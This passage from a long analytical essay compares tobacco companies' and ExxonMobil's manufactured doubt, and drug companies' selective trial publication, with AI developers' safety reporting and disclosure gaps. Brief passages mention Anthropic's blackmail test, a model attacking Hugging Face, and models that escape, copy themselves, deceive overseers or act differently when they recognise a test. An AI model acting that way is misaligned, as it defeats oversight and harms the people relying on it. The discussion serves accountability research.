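The punishment was mild compared with the offence. The government had wanted the companies to hand over past profits, but the appeals court ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law did not allow it. Kessler made the companies keep their litigation documents public for another 15 years and dissolved some of the industry's research and trade bodies, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*. She also ordered them to publish corrections. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering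 Verdict* reports that these reached cigarette packs in November 2018 and about 200,000 shops only in 2023, 69 years after the "Frank Statement".

By 2007 the industry had changed its argument. Cigarette makers facing lawsuits were claiming that everyone had always known smoking was harmful, so smokers had only themselves to blame, according to the Stanford historian Robert Proctor (Medical Xpress, *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says*, 2007). That claim is hard to reconcile with the decades the same companies had spent telling people there was no proof of harm.

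### What Exxon and Mobil knew and said

Exxon's scientists began warning its executives about global warming in 1977. In a 1982 internal briefing, they estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.3 to 3.1°C. They also wrote that there was no unambiguous evidence that warming had begun, and that nobody was likely to detect it before 1995. The "potentially catastrophic events" they mentioned included the melting of the Antarctic ice sheet, which could flood much of the US East Coast.

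In public, Mobil and later the merged company ExxonMobil cast doubt on climate science. They regularly bought space on the opinion page of *The New York Times* for advertorials, which are advertisements that look like editorials. In 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate the Kyoto climate treaty, Mobil wrote in one that climate science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". In 2000, ExxonMobil ran an advertorial titled "Unsettled Science" with a chart of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the Atlantic. The scientist who had produced the data called this "very misleading", because temperatures in one part of the ocean do not represent those of the whole planet.

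Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, measured the difference. They collected 187 documents and coded whether each one accepted that climate change is real and caused by people, doubted it, did both, or took no position. One author coded every document. Both then separately coded a random sample of 36 and agreed on the overall position of 89% of them.

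| Type of document | Total | Took a position | Accepted human-caused warming | Expressed doubt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 80% | At most 5% |
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 83% | 2% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% | 17% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 81% |

The percentages cover only documents that took a position, and they don't count reasonable doubt against the company. Supran and Oreskes treated doubt that the planet was warming as reasonable in documents published by 1990, and doubt that people were the cause as reasonable in documents published by 1995. They chose those years because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, had reached each conclusion by then.

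The rule has a large effect on the internal documents, nearly all of which date from before 1990. Without it, only 3 of 18 accepted human-caused warming without expressing doubt, while 11 mixed acceptance with doubt and 4 expressed only doubt. Like most climate scientists at the time, Exxon's staff expected carbon dioxide to warm the planet but were not sure that the warming had started, so the "80%" does not mean they were certain. The advertorials are harder to defend because so many came after the IPCC had reported, including nine in 1997 alone that expressed doubt.

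ExxonMobil's scientists published dozens of papers and contributed to IPCC reports, and Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had not suppressed climate science. They objected that it contributed "quietly to the science and loudly to raising doubts about it". Few people outside universities read the papers, while millions saw the newspaper in which the company ran advertorials, which cost about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars.

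The difference became public in 2015, when journalists published some of ExxonMobil's internal documents. The company accused them of picking out damaging statements, put documents on its own website, and challenged people to read them all and decide for themselves. The 2017 study responded to that challenge, and 22 of the 32 internal documents it used were among those the company had published.

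### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil replied in the same journal in October 2020, through its vice president for research, Vijay Swarup. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* sets out his main arguments:

- Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, so Mobil's advertorials could not contradict Exxon's private research.
- The study covered only a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, and the environmental group Greenpeace had selected them.
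- An expert on this kind of analysis had reviewed the study and questioned its method.

The objection that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies was a good one, because a company can contradict only what it knows itself. *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) answered it with a Mobil report from 1983. The report noted considerable scientific uncertainty, but also that a doubling of carbon dioxide might warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C and flood many coastal cities. It warned that public concern could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. Mobil therefore knew about the danger of warming and the threat to its business years before it ran the advertorials. ExxonMobil also kept expressing doubt after the merger.

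Supran and Oreskes answered the complaint about selection in an addendum to their study, for which they searched the newspaper's archive and examined 1,448 advertisements. Few concerned climate change. Among those from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on its cause, 72% expressed doubt, compared with 81% in the original study. Over all years the figure was 51%. The original collection therefore exaggerated the share somewhat, but doubt was still the most common position.

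The argument based on the critical review is the weakest of the three. Supran and Oreskes pointed out that ExxonMobil had hired the reviewer for its defence against lawsuits, and that Swarup's comment disclosed only that the company had requested the review. ExxonMobil objects that Rockefeller money supported the 2017 study and some of the journalism that led to it. Readers have reason to be wary of both sides' funding, but they can check the documents themselves.

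### How accurate the company's forecasts were

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares actual warming with each of the 16 temperature projections found in company documents and papers from 1977 to 2003. Twelve of the projections came from models that ExxonMobil's scientists had built or run.

Ten of the 16 projections, or 63%, matched the later measurements within the margin of error. Some graphs contained several projections, and counting each graph or table once gives 10 of 12, or 83%. The projected warming averaged 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C in independent scientists' models. The company's scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the IPCC announced that it had detected a human influence on the climate.

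The uncertainty in ExxonMobil's projections is more useful than their accuracy for judging what the company believed, because a company can make a correct forecast without knowing it is correct. ExxonMobil's uncertainty range was about as wide as other scientists' and excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming. Yet in 2013 the company's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, publicly called climate models "not competent".

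ExxonMobil's handling of stranded assets, the reserves of oil, gas and coal that a company could not sell if governments limited warming, is closer to silence than to spreading doubt. Several ExxonMobil studies estimated how much carbon people could still emit, with results close to today's estimates. In the 2017 study, 24 of the 187 documents touched on stranded assets, but none of the advertorials did. Supran and colleagues knew of no case of the company alerting investors, consumers or the public to this limit on emissions. However, the 2017 study left out shareholder reports, so the evidence about silence towards investors is less complete than the evidence about the advertorials.

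By January 2023, American cities, counties and states had filed dozens of lawsuits accusing ExxonMobil and other companies of deception or of responsibility for climate damage. Supran and Oreskes have given expert advice in some of them. New York's attorney general accused ExxonMobil of misleading investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules, and lost at trial in December 2019. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court declined to block Honolulu's suit against several oil companies. Neither decision settled whether ExxonMobil deceived the public about climate science, so the claim that it did still rests mainly on historians' work, while the tobacco record is supported by a court's findings.

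### Where AI developers differ

| Question | Tobacco companies | ExxonMobil | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did insiders believe? | By the late 1950s, many accepted that smoking causes lung cancer | By the early 1980s, its scientists expected fossil fuels to warm the planet | Some leaders and staff think AI could kill everyone, and others do not |
| What did the public hear? | There was no proof | The science was too uncertain to act on | Anything from warnings of extinction to nothing |
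| Had the harm happened? | Yes | Not detectably until the 1990s | There have been break-ins and cyberattacks, but no catastrophe |
| Did outside scientists agree about the danger? | Yes, from 1964 at the latest | Yes, from about 1995 | No |
| How did private views come out? | Leaks and lawsuits | Journalists and the company's own release | Mostly staff who spoke openly |

The biggest difference is that AI leaders have described the danger themselves. The tobacco equivalent of the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* would have been cigarette makers declaring in 1954 that smoking might kill millions of people. Kayser-Bril also stresses this contrast but distrusts the warnings. He notes that Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models in March 2023, but none of them then paused. Tobacco companies told the public that smoking was safer than they privately believed, whereas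 some AI developers act less cautiously than their public warnings would suggest.

Some industry leaders, including Mistral's Arthur Mensch and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, dispute the danger. They would be manufacturing doubt only if they privately accepted the evidence, and no public document suggests that they do. The parent companies of two AI developers have used the tobacco industry's argument about another product. In a March 2026 trial over whether social media is addictive, experts for Meta and Google's YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products. Their defense in court is very little evidence of what Meta and Google believe about catastrophic risk.

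AI is also a harder case because the science is less settled. Because the IPCC had published its conclusions, Supran and Oreskes could say when doubt about climate change stopped being reasonable, but there is no such date for AI. Researchers who applied the same rule to AI developers today would have to excuse every expression of doubt about extinction. They could still fault a misleading account of a break-in, because they could check it against computer logs and investigators' reports.

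AI developers' safety tests are in some ways like the mouse experiments of 1953. Anthropic's blackmail test took place in an artificial setting, and a sceptic can reasonably ask whether a model would do the same in ordinary use. Cigarette makers raised a similar doubt about the mouse experiments and used it to tell the public there was nothing to worry about. Amodei, by contrast, used Anthropic's result to argue for regulation.

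Exxon is a better comparison than the tobacco companies for a harm that lies in the future. Its scientists produced a useful range for warming before they could detect any, which suggests that a company can make an estimate despite uncertainty. But they could rely on the physics of carbon dioxide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems would escape human control, so a developer's internal figure might be little more than an informed guess. Altman therefore has better grounds for saying he does not know how anyone could estimate the chance of extinction than Tillerson had for stressing uncertainty about the climate in 2013.

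### Calls for more research

Calls for more research were central to the tobacco strategy, and AI developers make them too. Almost everyone who works on a poorly understood danger wants more research, so calling for it is weak evidence that a company is stalling. What the company proposes to do in the meantime is better evidence. The cigarette makers promised research and went on selling cigarettes. Mobil publicly argued in 1997 that more fact-finding should come before binding limits on emissions. Both wanted the research to delay action against their products.

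AI developers have done something similar at times. Anthropic argued early on that too little was known for strict rules, which was probably right in 2023 but also suited the company. By September 2026, Amodei was instead citing the lack of knowledge as a reason to slow down, and OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra. Cigarette makers, by contrast, never proposed cutting sales while research continued.

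The similarity is therefore only partial. AI developers call the research urgent but still sell new models, so critics can fairly say that the research has delayed the products very little. But the developers have not used uncertainty to tell customers that the products are safe, as the "Frank Statement" did.

### Paying outside experts

Cigarette makers funded outside scientists through the body they announced in 1954, and Kessler found that lawyers steered some of the money. ExxonMobil paid for the review it used against Supran and Oreskes. AI developers also fund outside researchers. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several charities, announced a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research.

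Tobacco companies funded research to cast doubt on the danger of smoking, while much of the research that AI developers fund looks for dangers in their own kind of product. A grant from an AI developer could still influence what researchers study, or make them reluctant to criticize the company that pays them. The tobacco industry's interference in research was serious. Lawyers chose projects, companies blocked publication, and experts hid who paid them. No public evidence shows AI developers doing this to the outside researchers they fund.

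OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is the closest thing to a warning sign. If the company dismissed them to control what the outside evaluator METR learned, rather than to protect legitimate secrets, the comparison with tobacco companies would be much stronger.

### Concern about the risk, silence about the product

The closest parallel is ExxonMobil after it had mostly stopped disputing climate science. From 2005 its advertorials began to accept climate change, but nearly always indirectly, by discussing ways to cut emissions. None stated outright that it was real and caused by people. Of the 15 that accepted it in this way, 13 used the word "risk". One from 2007 described steps to address "the risk of climate change" and gave industry, consumers and policymakers a role in the solution. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes,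 2021) analysed the wording of 180 documents and found that the company's public language emphasized climate "risk" and consumers' "demand" for energy. Readers could learn from such language that there was a problem without learning that the advertiser's product was a main cause.

Altman's warning to the Security Council and OpenAI's reply to California's lawsuit may both be true, but they spread responsibility across all of humanity or an industry, much as ExxonMobil spread it across everyone who uses energy.

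AI developers resemble tobacco and fossil fuel companies much less where they have described dangers in their own models, as Anthropic did in its S-1 and OpenAI did with Astra. The order of events also differs. ExxonMobil shifted to describing climate change as a risk when openly doubting it had become harder to defend, while Altman was warning about superhuman AI before OpenAI existed.

Both kinds of company also put more detail in documents that few people read. ExxonMobil published its findings in scientific journals, and AI developers put theirs in model cards, safety frameworks and securities filings. But ExxonMobil manufactured doubt with advertorials that contradicted its papers, while AI developers mostly stay silent about the danger in their advertisements.

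If the court in California's case against OpenAI agrees that the company's public assurances about its testing were misleading, OpenAI will have given the public a more reassuring account of its product than its own records supported. That would resemble the tobacco companies' conduct far more than its leaders' statements about extinction do.

General warnings could also help AI developers in court, as common knowledge of smoking's dangers helped cigarette makers. A developer might argue that everyone knew AI was dangerous and that customers used it anyway. This argument would work better for AI companies than it did for cigarette makers, because AI companies issued the warnings themselves. It would help them least against a victim who had never used the product, or who had needed to know about a fault in a particular model.

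### The documents that would settle the matter

Public statements cannot settle the remaining questions, but the tobacco and oil cases suggest which internal documents could.

| Question | Documents needed | What would make the case more like tobacco or oil |
|---|---|---|
| Do executives who dismiss the danger believe what they say? | Their private messages and their companies' safety plans | Preparations for a scenario they call impossible in public |
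| Do companies have estimates they do not publish? | Internal forecasts and papers for the board | A range much worse than the one their leaders give, or a range where they say none is possible |
| Why did OpenAI not disclose some incidents? | The full list of incidents, with staff's ratings and the reasons for each decision | Staff rated an incident as serious, and managers withheld it to avoid lawsuits or bad press |
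| Do companies avoid tests that might go badly? | Test plans, cancelled experiments and messages about them | Someone cancelled a test because the result could become evidence |
| Do companies control the experts they fund? | Grant contracts, selection records and comments on drafts | A company chose projects for their likely results or blocked publication |

Drafts of public statements would also help. SourceWatch's *The Frank Statement original draft* describes a version of the 1954 advertisement with handwritten notes and crossed-out text, which lets readers see what the companies considered telling smokers and then removed. An AI developer's drafts of testimony or a safety framework could show whether a risk scenario was missing from the final version because nobody thought of it or because a lawyer took it out.

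To compare a company's internal views with its public statements, researchers would need a reasonably complete set of documents, because plaintiffs and journalists tend to publish the most damaging ones first. They would also need a rule for sorting the documents, chosen in advance, and a fair way to treat doubts that were reasonable at the time. The results could also clear a company. If OpenAI's internal forecasts were as uncertain as Altman's public answers, that would be good evidence that he was not hiding a specific estimate.

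The lack of such documents today is not evidence of innocence. About 40 years passed between the "Frank Statement" and the publication of Brown & Williamson's papers, and 38 between Exxon's first internal warnings and the reports of 2015. OpenAI is only 11 years old. Outsiders may not have to wait as long this time, since AI researchers speak far more openly than tobacco scientists did and California has already used a subpoena to get information from OpenAI.

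The records also have to be kept until someone asks for them. During the federal tobacco case, Kessler found that 11 Philip Morris executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" had violated her order to preserve documents. She fined the company $2.75 million and barred the 11 from testifying, but these penalties could not restore any lost documents.

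## Drug companies and mandatory disclosure compared

A company must submit its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new medicine in the United States. Researchers can therefore compare what drug companies told doctors with what they told the FDA, without waiting for leaks or lawsuits. They have found selective publication, in which favorable results reach medical journals but not unfavorable ones. Drug regulation also provides decades of evidence on what a legal duty to disclose can achieve, while AI developers have only recently come under such duties.

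### Trials of older antidepressants

A drug company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application, and must state in advance how it will measure success. It later submits the results with the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves. The FDA therefore has the results of disappointing trials even when the company keeps them out of the journals.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used those files to check the published record on 12 antidepressants. They identified 74 trials with 12,564 patients and looked for a journal article on each, writing to the manufacturer if they could not find one.

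| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials (94%), while the FDA saw them in 38 of 74 (51%).

In the 11 trials published as positive, the drug had failed on the measure the company chose beforehand, and each article highlighted another measure on which the drug did better. Nine of the 11 articles left out the original measure's result. Turner and colleagues could detect the switch only because the FDA had the original plans.

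The drugs worked better than a placebo on average, but the benefit looked 32% larger in the articles than in the FDA's full data. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the 22 unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. Editors' preference for positive results could explain some of these. It explains the 11 switched results less convincingly, because somebody writing each article chose which result to put first.

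### Trials of newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and companies published all 15 accurately. They also accurately published 7 of the other 15, or 47%. For the older drugs, the figure was 11% after the researchers reclassified one trial.

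Six of the remaining eight trials never appeared in a journal. The other two appeared only in a combined article, which handled dropouts differently and reported a positive result. Five of the six unpublished trials were of one drug, vilazodone. The company had run seven trials of it, but a doctor would have found only two in the journals, both successful.

Published results exaggerated the drugs' benefit about half as much as before, and the researchers found no selective publication for the two newest drugs. They thought new disclosure rules had played a major part, but acknowledged that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement without them. Four drugs are also a small sample, and both studies covered only the drugs' effectiveness, not their safety.

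### Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. It was easier on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs. To confirm this, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, which randomly assigned more than 8,000 patients to Vioxx or to naproxen, an older drug, for about nine months. Merck announced the results in March 2000. Patients on Vioxx had fewer stomach problems but were five times as likely to have a heart attack.

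Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, rather than that Vioxx harmed it. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show which explanation was right. The trial appeared in a leading medical journal that November, but the article left out three of the 20 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. When the journal's editors objected in 2005, its authors replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date set in advance.

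Merck was much less open when its sales staff spoke to doctors. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005) uses over 20,000 pages of internal documents to describe how the company trained more than 3,000 sales representatives. Waxman was a Democratic congressman writing for fellow Democrats on the committee investigating Vioxx, and he had no documents from Merck's competitors for comparison.

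After the VIGOR trial, Merck gave its representatives a "Cardiovascular Card" to show to worried doctors. According to the card, patients on other anti-inflammatory drugs were eight times as likely to die from heart attacks and strokes as patients on Vioxx. The card left out VIGOR and used trials from before the drug's approval. In those trials, fewer than 300 patients had taken the dose used in VIGOR for more than six months. FDA scientists had serious concerns about combining the trials to judge safety.

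In February 2001, the FDA's advisers voted that doctors should learn about the heart attacks in VIGOR. The next day, Merck ordered its representatives not to bring up the study. If a doctor asked about it, they were to say they could not discuss it because it was not on the drug's label. Waxman pointed out that the law allowed them to discuss safety evidence that was not on the label.

One training document, "Dodge Ball Vioxx", listed questions that doctors might ask about safety and gave the correct response as "DODGE!", according to California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks*. California Healthline's *Merck Officials Explain Internal Documents Related To Safety Risks of Vioxx* reported that Merck's top lawyer, Kenneth Frazier, said this was the name of a game that taught representatives to answer in FDA-approved language. Frazier's explanation of the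 game may be true, but it does not excuse the Cardiovascular Card.

The FDA and Merck negotiated until April 2002 over a new label, which mentioned the heart attacks but described their significance as "unknown". Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004, after patients taking it in another trial had significantly more heart attacks and strokes than patients on a placebo. By then, Americans had filled more than 100 million prescriptions. Waxman cited an estimate that the drug might have caused heart attacks, strokes or other serious complications in 88,000 to 140,000 Americans.

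The first of more than 3,800 lawsuits over Merck's drug Vioxx reached a Texas jury in 2005, Daily reported in *Merck used ‘dodge ball’ on Vioxx questions-lawyer*. The jury awarded $229 million in punitive damages. According to The Garden Island, Merck had estimated in a 2001 memo that it could make that much extra profit by delaying a warning on the label. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 2008 for lack of evidence that Vioxx had caused the death at issue, and Merck won most of the cases that went to trial. In November 2007, it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the remaining claims, without admitting fault.

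Merck's conduct towards doctors comes close to meeting all four conditions for strategic silence. It had a finding about its own product and an occasion to speak whenever a doctor asked about heart attacks, but it told its staff not to answer. The 2001 memo suggests a motive. Outsiders know of no AI case with evidence this complete. But Merck was not silent towards the FDA, which had the VIGOR data and took two years to get them onto the label.

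### Rules for approval, labels and trial results

Many drug rules are older than Vioxx. Since 1962, companies have had to show the FDA that a new drug is effective as well as safe, and labels must warn of known risks. These rules gave the regulator information, but doctors still relied heavily on journals and sales representatives.

Later rules gave the public more direct access to trial results. The government launched a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. The following year, registrations rose by 73% in five months.

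In 2007 Congress required companies to register most drug trials after the earliest phase and to post basic results, generally within a year of finishing. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* describes the duty, which also covers medical devices. A company can no longer blame a journal for a missing result, because it can post the result itself. The same law let the FDA order safety changes to a drug's label, which it had to negotiate in the case of Vioxx.

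Many companies and researchers do not comply. The FDA reported in April 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the website. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined or how many of the trials tested drugs.

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Some surely do, but some of the missing trials were publicly funded, and a university with no product to sell may just have neglected the paperwork. Enforcement has also been weak. As of 2022, the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected, according to Turner and colleagues. In its 2026 reminders, it asked only for voluntary compliance.

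Compulsory registration has therefore reduced silence but not ended it. It has also made silence measurable, because the FDA can calculate the share of missing results only if it knows which trials took place.

### How AI safety reports compare

AI developers publish their safety tests mainly in model cards, also called system cards or model reports. They have much more control over these than a drug company has over the evidence it gives the FDA.

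| Question | New drug in the United States | New frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests? | The company, in a plan it files with the FDA beforehand | The developer, usually without a public plan |
| Who sees the raw results? | The company and the FDA | The developer and any outside evaluators it invites |
| Must unfavourable results appear? | Yes, for most trials after the earliest phase | California requires a summary of catastrophic risk assessments, but not a list of every test |
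| Does a regulator have to approve the product before sale? | Yes | No |

A developer that runs 20 tests and reports the best 15 looks the same to outsiders as one that ran only 15. Researchers in other fields call the missing results the file-drawer problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks developers to explain how they deal with this problem and whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results.

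Turner and colleagues compared the published results on antidepressants with a regulator's complete set. Nobody has done this for AI, because no regulator has a complete set of results. Researchers have instead looked for gaps in the published reports.

### What the reports leave out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It cites Vioxx and tobacco as warnings of what happens when companies present safety evidence selectively. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because all three were among the most detailed available, and they let the companies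 comment on the assessments.

Each report left out something that affected how dangerous the model looked:

- OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. It scored 59%, the same as an earlier model, o1. The test's makers later used a harder version, in which a model had to find all the correct answers. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.
- Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat them on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest.
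- Anthropic reported results from a private 33-question test of knowledge about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers could not judge how hard it was.

None of this proves that the companies hid anything. The makers of the virology test recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report, and Anthropic had security reasons to be careful with its questions. But OpenAI's choice of version determined whether readers saw that the newer model was more capable, much as the choice of measure determined whether an antidepressant looked effective.

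None of the three reports gave concrete conditions under which the company would have changed its conclusion about the model's abilities. The FDA requires drug companies to make a similar commitment when they choose a trial's main measure. Without such a commitment, a developer can look at the results and then decide what counts as dangerous.

Other developers disclosed less. Meta gave minimal details and no numerical results for its weapons-related tests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical information in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical information was often in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety sections that warn that a model "may generate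 harmful content" without explaining how anyone tested it or what went wrong.

AI developers do publish some alarming results. The Future of Life Institute noted, for example, that OpenAI disclosed it was treating GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry under its safety framework. A high score on a virology test can make an AI model look impressive as well as dangerous, whereas a failed antidepressant trial only makes the drug look worse. Developers therefore have less reason to hide a dangerous ability than a failed safeguard.

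AI companies also have to explain why a model with such abilities is safe to release. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes them for usually not doing so, even when the model's scores seem high. Such a model may be safe partly because safeguards stop it from using its abilities to help an attacker. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards, since a model that looks harmless with them may be dangerous if someone bypasses them.

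### Late reports and changing models

A drug company must send the FDA its trial results before it can start selling a drug. AI developers have released models before publishing any safety results. In April 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Fortune (2025) reported that the company still had not published a model card. Google said it had tested the model before release and that a report would follow. OpenAI had released Deep Research, a research agent, weeks before publishing its report on the agent.

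*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) measures delays in publishing results from a broader range of tests, including tests for fairness. Developers published 13% of the dataset's 1,493 results after releasing the model. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after the model's release. The later reports were generally more thorough, so some delays may reflect extra work, but people had already been using the models without the information.

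Reports that accompany a release can also miss models that a company uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends regular reports on these models, for example every three months. An unreleased model was among those that attacked Hugging Face, so a model can be dangerous before its release.

A developer can change a model after release without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one the company had tested. DeepSeek, for instance, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it replaced the underlying model several times, though it recorded upgrades in a public log. Patients, by contrast, can assume that a pill contains the drug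 the company tested, because regulators inspect factories and control changes to the product.

Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine companies had terms of service that restricted or might discourage testing. One person did the scoring and a second checked the evidence, so small differences between companies' scores mean little.

Developers also build agents on top of models they have already tested, and the results for those models may not apply to an agent working unsupervised. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 agents, only four of which had their own system cards.

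### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators invited by a developer come closest to having the FDA's access. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR tried to indicate in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) where its conclusions relied on evidence that the public could not see.

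*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses exit clauses, which let a developer block publication of a detailed report. An exit clause may persuade a reluctant company to agree to an assessment, but it also lets the company withhold bad news, as drug companies once could with unpublished trials. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval, although METR removed some supporting context and did not mark every omission.

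Unlike the FDA, evaluators also depend on developers' continuing goodwill. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest developers had weakened important safety commitments.

Giving regulators more information would not necessarily help the public. The FDA had the results of all 74 antidepressant trials while doctors were reading a selection that made the drugs look much better. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that tracks 13 organizations' disclosures, warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly send information about AI through channels the public cannot see. The European Union's AI Act gives officials far more information than the public, so it could likewise leave the public with a more flattering picture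 than regulators have.

### Where the comparison fails

A drug has a defined use, and researchers can measure what it does. Merck could give Vioxx to about 4,000 people with arthritis and naproxen to another 4,000, then count the heart attacks in each group. A general-purpose AI model has no single use, and loss of control has no agreed measure. A model might copy itself to another computer, deceive its overseers or slowly gain influence over its successors, and a test for one of these could miss the others.

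Catastrophes are also too rare to count, and a clean test result rules out less than it seems to. Suppose a developer runs a model 300 times and it never escapes. The true escape rate could still be as high as 1% per run, at the usual 95% confidence level, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 runs about 5% of the time. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 10,000 escapes. Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A model that recognizes a test might hide its behaviour, which is not a concern when a drug trial monitors a patient's heart.

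Merck could also take Vioxx off the market once the harm was clear. A developer cannot recall a model after people have downloaded its weights, and it may not be able to switch off one that has escaped.

Rules like those for drugs would suit some kinds of misuse better. Researchers can test whether a model helps people plan a biological attack by randomly giving some volunteers the model and others only an internet search, then comparing their plans. McCaslin and colleagues noted that Anthropic ran a controlled trial like this for Claude 4. A developer could register such a trial in advance, say which score would count as dangerous, and publish the result whatever it was. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies show an independent body any details too sensitive to publish, and that the body confirm in the public report that it has seen them.
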